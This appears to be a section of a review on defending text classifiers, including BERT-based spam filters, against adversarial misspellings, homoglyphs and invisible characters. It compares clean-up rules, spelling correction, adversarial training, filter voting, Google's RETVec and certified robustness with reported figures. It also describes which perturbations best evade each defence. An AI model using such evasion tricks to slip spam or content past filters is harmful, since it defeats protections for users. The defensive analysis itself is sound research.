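In *Data-Driven Mitigation of Adversarial Text Perturbation*, Bhalerao, Al-Rubaie and colleagues (2022) describe a program they built to clean up altered text in "engagement bait", Facebook posts that beg for likes, comments or shares. They compiled ten kinds of alteration from earlier research and public posts, and assigned each to one of three defences.

| Alteration | Example | Defence |
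|---|---|---|
| A character between all the letters | P.l.e.a.s.e | Remove alternating characters |
| A space between all the letters | l i k e | Remove alternating characters |
| An invisible character between all the letters | like | Remove alternating characters |
| Look-alike letters | lîke | Look-alike table |
| Several characters that form one letter | PLE/\SE | Look-alike table |
| Stray punctuation | lik,e | Word embeddings |
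| Random spaces | Pl ease | Word embeddings |
| Neighbouring keys | Plwase | Word embeddings |
| Swapped letters | sahre | Word embeddings |
| Repeated or missing vowels | likee, pls | Word embeddings |

The first two defences are fixed rules. One joins neighbouring single letters, then removes the repeated symbol from words in which about half the characters are neither letters nor digits. The other combines the Unicode Consortium's table with a hand-made list of 38 character combinations, such as "/\" for "A".

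The rule for alternating characters works only if the inserted character appears at least twice, so it would miss the spam that had a single invisible character in "funding". Deleting all invisible characters would have caught that spam.

For the remaining alterations, Bhalerao and colleagues designed embeddings that change little when the spelling changes little. They describe each word by its similarity to a few hundred index words, where d is the edit distance:

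similarity(a, b) = length of the shorter word / d(a, b)

Identical words have a similarity of twice their length. With "peace" as an index word, "please" scores 5/2 = 2.5 and "plaese" scores 5/3 = 1.67. A small neural network then converts the list of scores into an embedding that also reflects how people use the word.

On words from Facebook posts, hitting a neighbouring key moved the new embedding by 1.5% of the average distance between two random words, compared with 23% for FastText, which builds embeddings from short runs of letters. Random spaces moved the new embeddings further than FastText's, by 50% compared with 32%. The new method also has trouble telling apart real words with similar spellings, such as "probable" and "provable".

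To test the defences, the researchers altered every word of more than two letters in the test posts, choosing one of the ten alterations at random for each word. They measured performance by the area under the ROC curve, which is 0.5 for random guessing.

| Classifier | Unaltered posts | Altered posts | Altered posts after the two rules | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.713 | 0.612 | 0.649 | 37% |
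| FastText, 5,000 posts | 0.761 | 0.632 | 0.723 | 71% |
| FastText, 10,000 posts | 0.790 | 0.635 | 0.751 | 75% |

The rules cover only half of the alterations, so FastText must have handled many of the remaining misspellings. On unaltered posts, the rules left every score the same or raised it very slightly.

With the rules and the new embeddings together, the score was 0.704 on unaltered posts and 0.673 on altered ones. That is the smallest drop in the experiment, but FastText with the same rules scored higher on altered posts. The new embeddings look stronger in the paper's summary because the comparison there is with FastText without the rules. None of these alterations came from a search, so the scores are weak evidence of how well the defences would work against an attacker who can query the classifier and look for alterations the rules miss.

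### Spelling correction

Gao and colleagues ran a free spelling corrector on news items that DeepWordBug had altered to fool a word-level network, then classified the items again. The network sorts them into four topics, so guessing would give 25% accuracy.

| Edit to each chosen word | No attack | Under attack | After correction | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insert a letter | 88.5% | 12.3% | 82.1% | 92% |
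| Swap two letters | 88.5% | 14.8% | 77.3% | 85% |
| Substitute a letter | 88.5% | 12.3% | 74.9% | 82% |
| Delete a letter | 88.5% | 14.1% | 62.4% | 65% |
| Substitute two letters | 88.5% | 11.9% | 54.5% | 56% |
| Delete two letters | 88.5% | 14.3% | 33.7% | 26% |

With the corrector in place, the attacker gains a great deal by removing letters. A shortened word leaves the corrector fewer letters from which to recover the original, and it may be another correctly spelled word, as when "price" loses two letters and becomes "pie".

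Even one edit can leave a spelling corrector with many candidate words. Bhalerao and colleagues found 26 English words that are a single edit away from "like", including "bike", "live" and "lime". A corrector that ignores the rest of the sentence can only guess among them, perhaps by choosing the most common word.

Spelling correction was less effective against TextBugger. Microsoft's context-aware spelling service lowered TextBugger's success rate against Google's Perspective API from 60.1% to 35.6%, and DeepWordBug's from 33.5% to 16.5%. The service undid fewer than 10% of TextBugger's whole-word replacements, as expected, since the new words are usually spelled correctly.

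Gao and colleagues mention two drawbacks of the corrector they used. It can't process texts in batches, so it slows the system down a lot. It also removes evidence of disguise, such as the "V1agra" that Graham's filter had learned to recognise.

### Guessing the intended word

Pruthi and colleagues trained their own program to recover misspelled words, using film reviews in which they had misspelled words at random. The program describes each word by its first letter, its last letter, and how many times each letter appears in between. "Beautiful" and "beuatiful" therefore have the same description, so swapping inner letters has no effect. A recurrent network then predicts each intended word from its description and the rest of the sentence.

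The program has a vocabulary of 10,000 words and needs a fallback for the rest. Pruthi and colleagues tried three: passing the word on unchanged, using a second program with a vocabulary of about 78,000 words, and replacing the word with the neutral "a".

The attack was run again with each defence in place, so the attacker could look for misspellings that the defence handled badly. The table gives BERT's accuracy on SST sentences. "Words wrong" is the share of words that the program failed to restore in a separate test with misspellings throughout the text. Sensitivity is the share of an attacker's misspellings that reach the classifier as distinct inputs.

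| Defence | Words wrong | Sensitivity | No attack | One edit | Two edits | Recovery, one edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | | 90.3% | 45.8% | 24.6% | |
| Ordinary spelling corrector | 11.2% | | 89.0% | 67.0% | 55.0% | 48% |
| Pass the word on | 10.2% | 30.3% | 89.8% | 68.0% | 58.5% | 50% |
| Consult the second program | 6.9% | 14.7% | 89.3% | 73.0% | 67.5% | 61% |
| Replace with "a" | 10.6% | 11.3% | 88.3% | 75.0% | 68.0% | 66% |

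The second program restored the most words, but BERT was more robust when unidentified words were replaced with "a". Suppose an attacker can misspell a word in 200 ways. One program turns 14 of the misspellings into ten different wrong words, while another gets 21 wrong but replaces them all with "a". The more accurate program gives the attacker ten different inputs to try on the classifier, and only one of them has to change the label. The other gives the attacker only "a", which was chosen to be harmless.

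BERT's lead with "a" was only 2 points after one edit and half a point after two, which would be weak evidence on its own. The word-level network's results are stronger evidence. After one edit, its accuracy was 63.2% with either of the simpler fallbacks, 59.6% with the second program, and 58.6% with no defence.

Replacing words with "a" lowered BERT's accuracy on unaltered reviews by 2 points. On a test of whether two sentences have the same meaning, accuracy fell 5 points, from 89% to 84%, because the defence also replaced correctly spelled names. When an attacker made two edits, however, accuracy on that test was 82.5% with the defence and 31% without it, though the test had only 200 examples.

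Insertions remained the attacker's best option. With "a" as the fallback, BERT kept its full 88.3% accuracy against swaps but fell to 78.0% against a single inserted letter. Abad Rocamora and colleagues' objection to tests with strict rules also applies here, because none of the edits changed a word's first or last letter, which the program relies on.

Replacing misspelled words with a neutral word may work less well for a spam filter than for a sentiment classifier. The toy filter that treated unknown words as strong evidence of spam still caught the misspelled "free refinance", with a spam probability of 0.62. If the program replaces both words with "a", which has a weight of 0, the probability drops to 0.18 and the message gets through.

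### Retraining on altered texts

In adversarial training, developers train the classifier on both ordinary texts and altered texts that keep their correct labels. The published results seem to contradict each other.

Gao and colleagues retrained a network on 20,000 texts altered by DeepWordBug and on the originals. Its accuracy on altered texts rose from about 12% to 62%, while its accuracy on unaltered ones fell slightly. Retraining also lowered TextBugger's success rate, with little effect on accuracy on unaltered texts. But when Pruthi and colleagues repeatedly retrained BERT on misspellings that fooled its current version, its accuracy on texts with one adversarial edit rose only from 45.8% to 47.0%, and with two edits it fell from 24.6% to 20.2%. The simpler method of adding random misspellings to the training data lowered BERT's accuracy against both attacks.

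Tokenization is probably part of the explanation. A word-level network that has learned to handle UNK in place of important words can handle almost any misspelling. BERT receives different fragments for each new misspelling, so what it learns about one may not help with the next. Pruthi and colleagues found that BERT made few errors on the altered training texts but still failed when the attack misspelled other words.

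The test used on the retrained classifiers probably matters even more. After retraining, Pruthi's attack searched all the permitted edits again and needed only one to work. Gao and colleagues don't describe a new search against their retrained network.

Salman and colleagues also retrained BERT, but tested it on edits that nobody had tuned to the retrained model. They altered a tenth of the spam in their training data, using every kind of edit they studied. After retraining, BERT detected 99.5% of spam with homoglyphs, up from 41.3%. BERT can evidently learn to handle altered text, even when it receives that text as odd fragments, as long as the attacker doesn't look for new weak points.

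Retraining doesn't always work well against random edits, either. Bhalerao and colleagues' FastText embeddings scored 0.649 on altered posts when trained on 5,000 altered and 5,000 ordinary posts, and 0.635 when trained on 10,000 ordinary posts. The two clean-up rules raised the score far more. The altered posts were much more heavily edited than the text messages, with a change to nearly every word.

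### Attacks left out of training

Developers can't train a filter on tricks that nobody has thought of yet. To simulate this, Salman and colleagues trained another copy of BERT on only two kinds of edit, inserted letters and invisible characters, and tested it on the other kinds. The table shows the share of altered spam it caught.

| Edit | No adversarial training | Trained on two kinds | Trained on all kinds |
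|---|---|---|---|
| Insert a letter (in both training sets) | 96.9% | 99.5% | 99.7% |
| Invisible characters (in both training sets) | 94.9% | 98.7% | 94.6% |
| Insert a space | 94.1% | 96.4% | 98.7% |
| Delete a letter | 95.2% | 98.5% | 98.7% |
| Swap two letters | 95.9% | 99.2% | 99.5% |
| Visible look-alike | 96.4% | 99.5% | 99.2% |
| Homoglyphs | 41.3% | 79.7% | 99.5% |

Salman and colleagues conclude that robustness carries over almost completely to similar edits but not to homoglyphs, which change a character's encoding. The model trained on two kinds of edit still missed a fifth of the spam containing homoglyphs.

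BERT already caught at least 94% of the spam with visible edits, so there was little left to gain there. Partial training achieved about half of the gain from full training for inserted spaces and about two thirds for homoglyphs. The clear difference between kinds of edit may therefore be due in large part to how badly BERT handled homoglyphs at the start.

The paper also says in one passage that the altered training messages came from the training set, and in another that they came from the test set. If any came from the test set, the results for the fully trained model would be somewhat too good.

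Retraining on all the edits raised the share of legitimate messages flagged as spam from 0.30% to 0.82%. If 5% of incoming messages are spam, legitimate messages would rise from about 5% to 14% of everything the filter flags.

### Letting several filters vote

An edit that fools one classifier often fails on another, so Salman and colleagues combined several. Their system flags a message if at least one classifier classifies it as spam, which they call the minority rule. Their best group of three was fastText, an LSTM and BERT. They also tried replacing BERT with the copy trained on two kinds of edit. The figures in the last column are for traffic in which 5% of messages are spam.

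| System | Spam with homoglyphs caught | Legitimate messages flagged | Legitimate share of flagged messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT trained on all edits, alone | 99.5% | 0.82% | 14% |
| Three filters | 83.4% | 2.86% | 35% |
| Three filters, with the retrained BERT | 88.6% | 2.94% | 36% |
| Seven filters | 85.0% | 11.36% | 68% |

(For the third system, the text of the paper has 91.42% instead of 88.6%.)

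Voting helps mainly against edits the developers didn't anticipate. The voting group that included the partly retrained BERT caught 88.6% of the homoglyph spam, while that BERT alone caught 79.7%. A single model trained on homoglyphs caught even more and raised far fewer false alarms. Going from three filters to seven raised detection by less than 2 percentage points and quadrupled the false alarms, because each new filter adds its own mistakes.

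Stricter voting rules remove most of the protection. The group with the retrained BERT caught only 48.6% of the spam with homoglyphs when two of the three filters had to agree, and 20.6% when all three had to agree. Salman and colleagues still recommend these rules for banking messages and one-time passwords, where blocking a legitimate message does the most harm. The rules would reduce false alarms there, but spammers could easily evade the filters with homoglyphs.

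An attacker has to fool every filter at once to get a message past the minority rule. Nobody searched for such messages in this study, which reused the edits tested on the single filters. Detection rates may therefore be lower than reported against an attacker who can query the whole group.

### Encoders designed for misspelled text

Another defence changes how the model represents words, so that a misspelled word starts out close to the intended one. CharBERT, a 2020 variant of BERT, keeps the usual word pieces but adds a second representation built from the letters of each word. The two exchange information throughout the network. CharBERT's early training also includes restoring words that a program has misspelled. If a typo breaks a word into odd pieces, the model still has most of the letters to identify it by. However, each misspelling is still a distinct input, so an attacker who can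 search through misspellings has as many to try as with BERT.

Google uses RETVec (Resilient & Efficient Text Vectorizer) in Gmail. It converts each word into a list of numbers and is trained to tolerate inserted and deleted letters, typos, homoglyphs and digits used as letters. It can encode any Unicode character without a fixed vocabulary or a table of look-alike characters. With about 200,000 parameters, it is small enough to run on a phone.

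By late 2023, Google had tested RETVec for about a year and put it into Gmail's spam classifier in place of the previous encoder. Amadeo quotes the company's figures:

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Spam detection rate | 38% higher |
| False alarms | 19.4% lower |
| Use of Google's machine-learning chips | 83% lower |

Most of the defences above reduce one kind of error but increase another, or add computation, whereas this one improved all three measures. The first figure is hard to interpret, because a detection rate above about 72% can't rise by 38% without passing 100%. Either the old classifier missed more than a quarter of the spam in the test, or the 38% refers to something else, such as a reduction in missed spam. The classifier is also only one part of Gmail's filter, and the figures don't separate altered spam from ordinary spam.

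Amadeo's experience fits the claim. Emails full of odd characters regularly reached his inbox in the first half of 2023 but had stopped being a problem by December. One inbox is weak evidence, and the senders may have changed their methods.

He also writes that RETVec identifies words by how they look, much like software that reads text from pictures, but he quotes Google describing an encoder that works on characters. His "similarity" probably refers to the training method, which teaches a network to give related inputs similar representations.

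### Guarantees within an edit distance

All the results so far describe particular attacks, and a better search might do more damage. A certificate rules this out for small changes. For a text s with the correct label y, a certificate within edit distance k promises that the classifier C also gives the label y to every text within k edits:

C(s′) = y for all s′ with d(s, s′) ≤ k

The direct way to certify that a classifier's prediction withstands a set of allowed edits is to test every text those edits can produce. An SST sentence can have more than 33,000 one-edit variants, and testing every two-edit variant is impractical.

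Abad Rocamora and colleagues avoid the test by limiting how far a single edit can move the classifier's output. Let g(s) be the margin, the score for the correct label minus the highest score for any other label. If one edit can never change the margin by more than G, the label is safe for at least

k = g(s) / G, rounded down

edits. With a margin of 2.4 and a G of 1, no combination of two edits can change the label, because the margin would still be at least 0.4.

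Their method, LipsLev, calculates G for a small character-level network by finding a limit for each layer and multiplying the limits together. In a normally trained network, the product is far too large to be useful. The lowest of three values on SST was 129, so a sentence would need a margin of at least 129 to be certified as safe against a single edit, and none was. The researchers therefore scale every layer during training so that G is at most 1.

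The next table gives results for the version of the network that certified the most texts within one edit. A text is "certified" if the network labelled it correctly and the method proved that the allowed edits could not change the label. The Charmer column gives accuracy after two edits.

| Texts | No attack | One edit, every text tested | Certified, one edit | Two edits, Charmer | Certified, two edits |
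|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST sentences | 69.7% | 45.2% | 18.7% | 26.1% | 1.8% |
| AG's News items | 74.8% | 62.1% | 38.8% | 46.5% | 13.9% |
| IMDB reviews | 74.6% | 67.4% | 31.4% | 59.8% | 5.9% |
| Fake-news articles | 98.0% | 92.0% | 91.3% | 79.3% | 75.3% |

(The last row is based on only 50 articles.)

On SST, the network could withstand any single edit in 45.2% of sentences, but LipsLev could prove this for only 18.7%. The proof assumes that every layer reacts as strongly as possible to the same edit, which rarely happens. The share of sentences that withstand any two edits is between 1.8% and 26.1%. An older method, which works with ranges of possible values, certified up to 33.9% of SST sentences against one edit, but it took longer than testing every edited version and can't handle two edits. LipsLev takes about two milliseconds per sentence.

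Training for the guarantee lowers accuracy on unaltered SST text to about 70%, compared with 86% to 89% for similar networks trained normally. The guaranteed distance is also far smaller than the number of edits published attacks allow. Swapping two neighbouring letters counts as two edits, so the guarantee covers one swap in fewer than 2% of SST sentences. Longer texts are easier to certify, presumably because one character matters less in them.

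A certificate guarantees that the label will stay the same even when it should change, as when "This is not funny" becomes "This is now funny". The guarantee covers only characters in the network's alphabet, which the researchers took from each dataset. A Cyrillic letter that never occurs in the dataset is therefore not covered unless the software first converts it to a letter in the alphabet.

LipsLev doesn't work for BERT or other transformers, the type of network behind today's language models. One obstacle is their tokenizers, which were also a problem for HotFlip. Another is that there is no general limit on how much a change in the input can alter a standard transformer's output. Other methods can handle more kinds of network by classifying many randomly altered copies of a text and counting the results, but their guarantees hold only with a certain probability.
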